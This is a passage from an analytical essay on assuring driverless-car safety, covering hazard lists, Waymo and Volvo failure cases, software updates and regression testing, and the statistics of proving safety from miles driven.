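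The estimate follows from the expected values of *N*₁ and *N*. A type with rate *λ* has a probability of *λm* × *e*^(−*λm*) of turning up exactly once in *m* miles, and the sum of these probabilities over all types is the expected value of *N*₁. The expected value of *N* is *Λm*, where *Λ* is the combined rate of all types. Dividing the first expected value by the second gives the sum of (*λ*/*Λ*) × *e*^(−*λm*) over all types. For each type, *λ*/*Λ* is the chance that the next encounter belongs to it, and *e*^(−*λm*) is the chance that it hasn't turned up before. The sum is therefore the chance that the next encounter is of a new type, and estimating it doesn't require knowing how many types there are.

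The estimate leaves out hazards that the car passed without anyone noticing. It applies only to driving like the driving in the log, so a low figure for Phoenix doesn't carry over to Boston. It also measures how often new hazards appear, but not how severe they are.

People also have to decide what counts as a type. If they label every such encounter "animal in the road", the label will soon repeat and the estimate will fall, but if they use "horse", "loose dog" and "deer at night", many labels will appear only once. A company could reduce the estimate to zero by using very broad labels, without making the car any safer. The labels are useful only if a car that can handle one encounter with a given label can handle the others.

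### Kangaroos

A functional insufficiency, where the design causes a hazard even though nothing has broken, is especially easy to leave off a list. Engineers can go through a car's parts one at a time, but they have no similar inventory of what its designers took for granted.

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with these hazards in road vehicles. It divides situations into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

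| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know about the situation** | Area 1: a pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Developers don't know about it** | Area 4: an unfamiliar design of bollard that the car avoids anyway | Area 3: an animal that moves in a way the software misreads |

Developers reduce area 2 by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives. They reduce area 3 by looking for situations they haven't thought of, which then move into one of the known areas. Under the standard, they have to show only that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that area 3 is empty. This is more realistic than demanding a complete list, but they still have to estimate the risk from situations they haven't identified. A Good-Turing estimate helps a little by giving the chance of meeting a new type of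 hazard in conditions like those of the tests.

Volvo came across an area 3 case in Australia. In 2017 David Pickett, the company's technical manager there, told the broadcaster ABC that kangaroos were confusing its animal-detection system. Volvo had developed the system in Sweden, where the large animals on the road are mostly moose. The system used the ground as a reference point for judging distance, so a kangaroo seemed farther away than it was in mid-hop, then closer when it landed.

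A simplified example shows how large such an error could be. Suppose a camera sits 1.3 metres above the road and uses the position of an animal's feet in the picture to calculate how far away the animal is, assuming the feet are on the ground. A kangaroo 40 metres away, with its feet half a metre in the air, will seem to be 65 metres away. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers the 25-metre difference in 0.9 seconds.

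Volvo clearly had large animals on its list, but it missed that its distance calculation assumed they stay on the ground. Australians know that kangaroos hop, and some engineers in Sweden knew how the calculation worked, but the hazard was obvious only to someone who knew both.

The case also supports looking for failures in advance. Volvo found the problem while it was still developing the system for Australia, because it had sent engineers there to film kangaroos. But it had to know beforehand that kangaroos might be a problem.

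### Flooded roads

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 involve hazards that any designer of a driverless car would probably think of. The first came after floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio in April. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

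The car had recognised the hazard, so Waymo must have considered flooding in some form. According to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026), the company described the problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways". The filing doesn't explain why the speed of the road mattered. Stopping on a fast road can itself be dangerous, so the designers may have wanted the car to be surer of the hazard before it stopped there. Having "flooded road" on a list was not enough to prevent the failure.

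Waymo restricted where and when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent fix, but they still encountered water in other forms. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. The company told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory was issued, although it said advisories were only one of the things it monitored. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) also describes a passenger whose taxi got stuck while trying to pull over for safety in a church car park that was also flooded. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main.

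In November, a storm in San Francisco sent water spouting out of manholes on Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A simple rule to stop for water would have helped the car in San Antonio, which failed to stop, but not this one, which made the traffic worse by stopping.

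These incidents were not frequent or especially harmful. AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports Waymo's count of one car that needed recovery in Atlanta and "a handful" that were delayed. People drive into floods too. But the incidents show how many different situations a single entry on a hazard list can cover.

### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones must be near the top of any list of hazards for freeway driving. Fox News reported that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had decided to recall 3,871 vehicles because they could drive through construction zones at speed.

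Waymo describes 13 of these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed these to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or to both.

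If the car ranked other hazards too highly, it may have recognised the cones and still chosen to drive between them. That problem is hard to find in a table with one hazard per row. "Hazard ahead in the lane" and "adjacent lane closed" form one of the 4,950 pairs. Each could have a sensible response, and the car could still fail when it had to choose between them.

Waymo's new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*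 (Potter). Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and filed another recall, but was still working on a permanent remedy at the time.

Waymo said the later incidents caused no collisions or injuries. We also can't work out a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, which could be a very large number. The incidents are better evidence about the list of failures than about the cars' overall safety. The company knew about closed lanes, had studied 13 failures in detail and had written software specifically to prevent them, but its cars still entered closed lanes.

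Some closures have no cones. Rivers describes a Waymo car that met police officers slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past them. On the same day as the new freeway recall, Waymo filed another about officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces that recall to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had evidently thought about officers giving directions, but not enough about what the car should do after losing sight of one.

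### Grouping situations into classes

Engineers can describe situations as combinations of features instead of listing each one separately. The German research project PEGASUS described traffic scenarios in layers, such as the road layout, temporary changes like roadworks, other road users and the weather. Six layers with five options each would give 15,625 combinations. A simulator could run all of them, so it seems the hazards might be finite.

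Engineers can always divide the world into a finite number of classes, but testing one member of a class is informative only if the car handles the other members in the same way, and that depends on the car. Suppose Waymo had a class called "flooded road" and tested it on a street with a 25 mph limit. If the problem was specific to faster roads, the car would have passed. Waymo could have split the class by speed, but it would have needed a reason to think speed mattered. Engineers often learn where the boundaries between classes are only when a car fails.

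Grouping situations by the response they require is more promising. A car doesn't need to identify the object ahead as a kangaroo, a sofa or a ladder if it can detect anything solid and avoid it. A laser sensor measures distance directly, so its reading wouldn't depend on whether an animal's feet were on the ground. For collisions with solid objects, this approach could replace a very long list with one requirement, much as the fence did for the robot arm.

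This approach works less well when the right response depends on what something means. A car can fit between traffic cones without touching them, floodwater may look like a flat road, and an officer's raised hand doesn't block the car. The Waymo recalls described here largely involved such cases, which is roughly what one would expect if the company had become good at avoiding solid objects but still had trouble with situations like these. A requirement such as "don't enter closed lanes" is also short, but to meet it the car has to recognise all the ways people close a lane.

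### Searching for failures automatically

Computers can search through far more situations than people can imagine. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, developed a method that looks for failures in a simulator and then changes the design to prevent them. It needs a simulation of the system, a score *J* for how badly the system does, and a probability *p*(*y*) for each set of outside conditions *y*, such as the wind. The method then samples conditions in proportion to

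*p*(*y*) × *e*^(*J*)

so that it finds conditions that are both plausible and harmful. Adding 1 to the score counts for as much as making the conditions about 2.7 times more likely.

Many earlier methods started from one set of conditions and made small changes that led to worse and worse results. They often found a single failure and missed others that were just as likely. Dawson and Fan instead draw many samples and alternate between finding failures and repairing the design, because each repair changes which conditions are dangerous. In tests that included a swarm of up to ten drones and a power grid with 57 nodes, their method found a more varied and representative set of failures than the earlier methods did. Using information about how the penalty score changes with the conditions also led to designs with penalty scores up to ten times lower, in up to half as many steps, compared with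 searching without that information.

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied a related idea to cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, then corrected the results for how rare such manoeuvres are in real traffic. This made the evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, and a speed-up of 100 would be enough to make the second city as easy to test as the first.

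That would be true only if the simulator contained all 1,000 types of hazard. In one version of the drone problem, 1,280 numbers describe the wind. The search can find a pattern of gusts that makes the drones lose contact with each other, but it will never find a hawk attack, because no combination of those numbers describes one. Dawson and Fan also assume that *p*(*y*) is known, from historical data or from the limits on where the system will operate, but there will be little historical data on rare conditions.

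Automated search works well when a list has the right entry but nobody has worked through all its forms. It might have found the San Antonio failure if the simulator included deep water and fast roads, and if the score penalised driving into deep water on a fast road. It could also try thousands of arrangements of cones next to other hazards. It would have been much less likely to find the kangaroo problem before someone added hopping animals to the simulator. Someone also has to write the score, and one that penalised only driving into water would not have penalised the car on Oak Street.

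### Aircraft

Aviation engineers have never had a complete list of possible failures either. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew at night into a cloud of volcanic ash near Java, and all four of its engines stopped. The weather radar hadn't shown the cloud because the ash was dry. Aviation still became very safe, so it may seem unreasonable to object to a driverless car because its list is incomplete.

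The objection is right that a list can be useful without being complete. Fisher and colleagues similarly worry that if regulators keep basing certification on the assumption that engineers can identify every hazard beforehand, they will hold back autonomous systems in all but the most static environments. That assumption could never hold for a robot that helps with healthcare in people's homes, for example.

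But aviation had other ways to deal with hazards the list left out. The crew of the 747 didn't know what had stopped their engines. They glided down, kept trying to restart the engines, succeeded once they were out of the ash, and landed in Jakarta with a windscreen they could barely see through. Nobody had properly planned for a hazard that could stop all four engines, but everyone survived because the people on board could improvise. Airlines and regulators then learned to route flights around ash clouds.

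When a driverless car meets a hazard that nobody listed, it can use only the capabilities its designers gave it. Its fallback of pulling over may still work, since that is often sensible even when the car doesn't know what is wrong. But the taxi in Atlanta drove into a flooded car park when it tried to pull over.

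## Why evidence expires when the software changes

Engineers can give a driverless car new abilities after deployment by updating its software, as Waymo did after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. But a test shows only how one version of the software performed in one set of conditions. To use the result as evidence about a later version, or about the same version in another city, engineers need some reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

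The usual assumption that hazards stay fixed is reasonable for a robot arm behind a fence, which may run the same program for years. A robotaxi gets new software regularly, and the streets around it change too. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), the report of a series of research workshops, concluded that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all" and called for safety arguments that keep adapting as the context changes.

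### Four kinds of change

A *release* is a version of the software that the company deploys to its fleet. A new release may change a few lines or half the program. Evidence about unchanged hardware stays valid, such as the car's stopping distance on a wet road under full braking. Tests of an unchanged piece of software also stay valid if it takes no information from the pieces that changed. Results from test drives are harder to carry over because they depend on the whole car. A million miles without a crash is evidence about the old release, and it counts towards the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

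Engineers may also retrain a single component, for instance after a neural network fails to recognise an unusual road sign. *The missing link* (2021) describes how to build safety cases for components that detect objects around a car, and much of such a case remains valid after retraining. The case keeps the same test images and the same structure, which depends on the task, such as detecting pedestrians. Engineers have to recheck the limits on how often the component makes particular mistakes, and can then recalculate the higher-level figures automatically. This saves a lot of work, but only if the original case named the right kinds of mistake. The test images also become less informative if engineers keep retraining the network until it passes the tests.

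Some systems learn while they operate, so their behaviour changes without a software release. For example, a home-care robot might learn how closely it can pass people from whether they complain. It might pass a little closer each week, and the robot in one house would soon behave differently from the robot next door. Tests done before deployment would cover only the behaviour both robots started with. Evidence stays valid for the parts that learning can't alter, such as a separate controller that stops the robot whenever it comes within half a metre of a person.

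The world can also change while the software stays the same. Rental scooters appeared in many American cities within months, and a company also changes its cars' surroundings when it moves them to a new city. Proofs about the program still hold, but the test conditions may no longer resemble the real ones. New conditions can also make an old weakness dangerous, since a car can't drive into a closed freeway lane until it uses freeways. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA, more than three years before the company offered freeway rides to the public.

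### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo designed its cars to move if they judged that they were in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account of how this went wrong.

The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes judged that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature for giving way to priority vehicles was older than this release, but Waymo said the behaviour appeared only after the prediction method changed.

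| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule |
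| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

None of these events caused a collision, and Waymo said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But in some of the reported incidents, the cars came close to children. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a letter from the Austin school district about a car that passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road.

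NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

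The older feature was useful as long as the cars correctly judged whether they were in the way. Tests that gave it correct predictions would have kept passing after August, since the feature hadn't changed. Tests of the new prediction method could also have looked good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks 100,000 predictions, of which 1,000 concern stopped school buses. The old method gets 5,000 wrong, including one about a school bus. The new method gets 3,000 wrong, which is 40% fewer, but 50 of those are about school buses, so the car is 50 times more likely to misjudge a stopped school bus.

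A change to one part of the software can make a harmless behaviour in another part hazardous, even if each part passes its own tests. Waymo's repair also addressed this interaction by stopping the car from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. That rule should keep working if Waymo changes its prediction method again, but it depends on the car recognising the bus's signals.

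### Tracing the effects of a change

Engineers use *change-impact analysis* to find which parts of a system a change could affect, and so which evidence they need to renew. They start with the part that changed, find every part that uses its output, then every part that uses the output of those, and so on. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes how developers usually do this for a safety case by hand, checking whether each piece of evidence still supports its claim, whether the case covers any new requirements and whether the logic still holds. Because a change's effects may not be obvious, the paper proposes a way to highlight some of them automatically.

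Here is how the analysis might go for a robotaxi with a new prediction method. The pieces of evidence are invented.

| Earlier evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| The distance the car needs to stop from 30 mph | Still valid, because the brakes are the same |
| The cameras recognise flashing red lights in 99.9% of test images | Still valid, if recognition doesn't use the predictions |
| A proof that the car pulls away from a stopped bus only if it judges that it is in the way | The proof still holds, but the judgement may be wrong more often |
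| 10,000 simulated encounters with stopped buses | Engineers need to run them again |
| Two years of driving among school buses | Describes earlier releases |

The proof remains correct after the change, which makes it easy to misread. It was reassuring only because the car's judgement used to be good.

Change-impact analysis, which is used to identify what needs retesting, would have connected Waymo's prediction method to the feature for priority vehicles. But it would also have connected the method to merging, overtaking, turning across traffic and almost everything else a car does around other people. When most of the car's driving needs retesting, the analysis doesn't help engineers much in deciding where to look first.

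### Running the old tests again

Engineers call it a *regression* when a change breaks something that used to work. In *regression testing*, they run the old tests on the new version and look for results that have got worse. Companies can automate most of this, so engineers can write a test after one failure and use it to check every later release for the same failure.

Rare regressions are hard to catch this way. Suppose a new release mishandles one in every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the company's tests include 100 such encounters, chosen at random. The chance that the release passes all of them is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A large fleet would soon run into the problem, though. Education Week (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". With 5,000 encounters, a fleet running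 this release would mishandle about five a week.

A company can do much better than 100 random tests. It can concentrate on dangerous situations, or run both versions on recordings of past drives and examine every case in which they disagree. The second method can reveal a change in how the software responds to school buses even if nobody thought to test for it. For example, the old version might stay stopped in a recording where the new version would go.

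The recordings become less reliable once the old and new versions disagree, because other road users would have reacted to what the new version did. A major release could also produce an enormous number of disagreements, and people have to decide which version was right. For example, moving off sooner to let a bus out is an improvement when an ordinary bus is pulling away from the kerb, but it is illegal in front of a school bus with its stop arm out.

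### Retraining a neural network

Engineers can trace the effects of a change only if they know what depends on what. In ordinary code, an engineer who rewrites the function that reads speed-limit signs can look up which other functions use it, and the rest of the program stays as it was. This narrows the search for unexpected effects, though it doesn't guarantee that the engineer will find them all.

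Retraining a neural network can change nearly all of its numerical settings. Each setting may affect how the network responds to many things, and there is usually no separate part for school buses that engineers could leave unchanged. If they add pictures of flooded roads to the training data, the network may get better at handling floods and slightly worse at handling cyclists in the rain. Engineers can't tell which behaviours changed from the pictures they added, so they have to measure the network's behaviour again.

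Engineers can make this easier by using several smaller networks and retraining one at a time, or by fixing some of a network's settings in place. But the other components still receive the retrained network's output, so the change can spread through them, as it did in Waymo's cars. (Waymo's recall report doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was a retrained network, a redesigned one or something else.)

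Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose automating the measurements. They express each piece of evidence in a safety case as a number or a logical formula, so that software can check the whole case after a change and highlight anything no longer valid. If the case requires a network to detect 99% of obstacles and the retrained version detects 98.5%, the claim fails, along with anything that depends on it. Their example is a factory vehicle that uses a camera to decide when to brake in an emergency.

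This approach suits a factory because the obstacles there are fairly predictable. The method can quickly find evidence that has become invalid, but it can't detect missing evidence that nobody thought to ask for. A safety case for Waymo's cars would have needed a figure for how often they wrongly judge that they are blocking a stopped school bus, but that need would have been much harder to see in August 2025 than it is now.

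Another proposal is to treat changes to learned components separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does this, assuming that existing engineering procedures are good enough for changes to conventional components. Engineers can reuse some of the original evidence. If testing the changed component doesn't settle a doubt about it, the doubt stays on record in the safety case, which is more honest than deleting it just because the team ran some tests. But the school-bus case shows the risk of looking only at the component that changed, because the feature that sent the cars past the buses hadn't changed.

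### What happened after the repair

Waymo's fix was itself a change, and NHTSA is now investigating it. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

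A query is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

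Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that share depends partly on how long the cars drove before and after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. Suppose NHTSA identified 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over 27 school weeks, the rate fell by half, from 4.4 a week to 2.2. If they all happened within nine weeks, it rose by half, to 6.7. A growing fleet would also meet more buses each week, which would make the record after the repair look worse than it was. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), based on the agency's opening document, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. We therefore can't tell from the published information whether the cars got better or worse.

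Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event in the company's recall report, and schools were closed for much of the summer. On the other hand, at least some of Austin's buses carry cameras to catch passing vehicles, so the cars would probably have received some citations if they had kept passing buses at the old rate.

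The later incidents may also have several causes. The original fault could have remained in some situations, or a new release could have introduced a different one. A better prediction method wouldn't have prevented the remote assistance error in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

To separate these causes, investigators need to know which software each car was running. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for the exact software version at the time of each incident. It also asked about every relevant design change since March 2020, any planned for the next 120 days, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that information, investigators could estimate a failure rate for each release, instead of one rate for "Waymo" that mixes several programs.

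### Why companies should still update

Companies should not keep software changes to a minimum, because updates can fix safety problems quickly. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, and finished more than three weeks before it filed its recall report. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do.

Freezing the software would also preserve its faults. Waymo's cars once risked hitting gates and chains across the road. A software release dated 7 November 2024 fixed this, and all 1,212 affected vehicles had it by 26 December (NHTSA, 2025). If a regulator had required Waymo to keep the version it had tested longest, the cars would have kept a known fault to get better evidence about everything else, and that evidence would still have become less relevant as the streets changed.

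A simple calculation shows when updates help. Suppose a car has 10 hazardous events per million miles. Each release removes a fifth of the existing danger but introduces new faults that cause 0.5 events per million miles. If *H* is the rate before a release, the rate afterwards is

0.8*H* + 0.5

The rate falls to about 5 after five releases and 3.3 after ten, so the company is right to keep updating. But the rate never falls below 2.5, because at that point each release adds as much danger as it removes. In general, this lower limit is *a*/*r*, where *a* is the danger each release adds and *r* is the share of existing danger it removes. Better regression testing that halved *a* would lower the limit to 1.25.

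The calculation unrealistically assumes that every release is equally good, and it leaves out changes in the world. But it suggests that both sides of the argument can be right at different times. When a car has many known faults, an imperfect update is likely to make it safer. As the company fixes those faults, a growing share of the danger comes from the updates, so the company has more reason to slow down and test them.

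A company can sometimes reduce a known danger without rushing out a repair. If a new release causes trouble, it can go back to the previous one, although it then loses whatever else the new release had fixed. It can also restrict where the cars drive while engineers work on the software. Waymo did this on the same day as the San Antonio flood by changing its maps and weather controls, according to NHTSA. This removed some of the immediate danger. Keeping the cars away from school buses is harder, because the buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city.

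Frequent updates also reduce how much driving a company can record on any one version of its software, and better regression testing doesn't change that.

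## What miles driven can and cannot show

Testing a driverless car's safety by driving it a long way and counting what goes wrong works well for common accidents but much less well for deaths. Human drivers typically go tens of millions of miles between deaths, so a car twice as deadly as a human driver could easily drive its first 50 million miles without killing anyone.

### What a clean record rules out

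Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, and a crash in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*). If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record rules out a rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence. Setting *e*^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3.0, so the car needs

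*n* ≥ 3.0 / *p*

miles without a failure. The 95% describes how often the test works. A car whose rate really is *p* or higher will pass at most one time in 20. That is different from a 95% chance that a car which passes is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe beforehand.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

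That is the best case. Every death increases the distance, because the record has to leave room for a car that was merely lucky to have so few. The same method gives these figures:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Stronger claims take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a company's cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, it would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars were safer than human drivers at all, the company would need 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer.

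Injuries and minor crashes are much easier to measure because they are much more common. At the human rates Kalra and Paddock used, the zero-failure distance is only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Whether test driving is practical therefore depends on which kind of harm the company wants to rule out.

### Failure rates that nobody can test

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aviation authorities expect a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. By the same bound, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

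In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low for software. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The combined system would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but showing that they did would take as much testing as before.

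Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has roughly an even chance of failing within the next *t* hours. A year without failure is therefore reason to expect about one more. To justify a claim that the program will run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would need to run it for about that long or have very strong grounds for confidence before they started.

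The target for cars is less strict. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, a rate some 270 times the aviation figure. A large fleet, which Waymo now has, can just about drive enough miles to test whether its cars meet that target.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning with no human driver on board, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes a comparison of its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences in that comparison.

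| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have played a part. But a fleet that averaged eight or more over this distance would have at most a 5% chance of having three or fewer, and the human benchmark is 58. The distance driven is therefore long enough to show a large improvement for serious injuries, provided that the benchmark is fair.

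Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but the crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data for others to check. Some of the remaining differences probably favour the human drivers. For instance, people fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo doesn't correct for this in its serious-injury benchmark.

### Counting the deaths

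Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 271.3 million miles. If there had been no deaths, that distance would have been enough to rule out a death rate of 1.11 or more per 100 million miles, slightly above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo would have driven far enough to rule out their rate about a week later.

According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, unoccupied Waymo car in San Francisco in January 2025. The other crash happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 14 September. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo car slowing to turn right into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. A motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away, according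 to the Waymo account quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

Waymo's serious-injury figures imply one serious-injury crash in the Phoenix area and two around San Francisco, and those three probably include the crashes that caused these two deaths. A later report in EVwire describes a death in Dallas, where an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo car that had slowed to about 5 mph. Dallas is not one of the five areas covered by the 271.3 million miles.

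Whether two deaths is a good result depends on the benchmark. The RAND figure covers the whole country in 2013, including freeways, where driving is safer per mile. A more suitable benchmark comes from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in and around four of Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the RAND figure partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, once for each vehicle, which is the right way to compare crash rates per vehicle.

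| Benchmark | Expected over 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 3.0 | 43% |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 6.0 | 6% |

On the better benchmark, Waymo's record looks promising but narrowly misses the usual 95% standard, and one more fatal crash would have raised the 6% to 15%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it thinks it hasn't driven far enough yet.

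Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo car's fault, but if we left both out, we would also have to remove the many blameless drivers from the human benchmark. If half of the 2.2 were blameless, the benchmark would fall to 1.1, and a record of no deaths would again only just reach it.

### An independent count

The rest of the IIHS study is valuable because it used a different method, in which Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They did this because, until June 2025, companies had to report contacts as trivial as a scrape in a car park to NHTSA, whereas people don't report roughly half of all crashes to the police.

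The researchers reduced 1,692 filings to 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened with the automation switched off, along with two that had incomplete descriptions. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 were or might be serious enough to report. Waymo cars without a driver had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower.

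The judgements were subjective, and some of the descriptions were vague or partly blacked out. But the judgements would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. To reach that number, more than half of its 372 driverless incidents would have to count, rather than the 64 that did.

Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers. Its crash rate was 3% above the human rate in the paper and 4% above it in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so we can conclude almost nothing about Austin from this result. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

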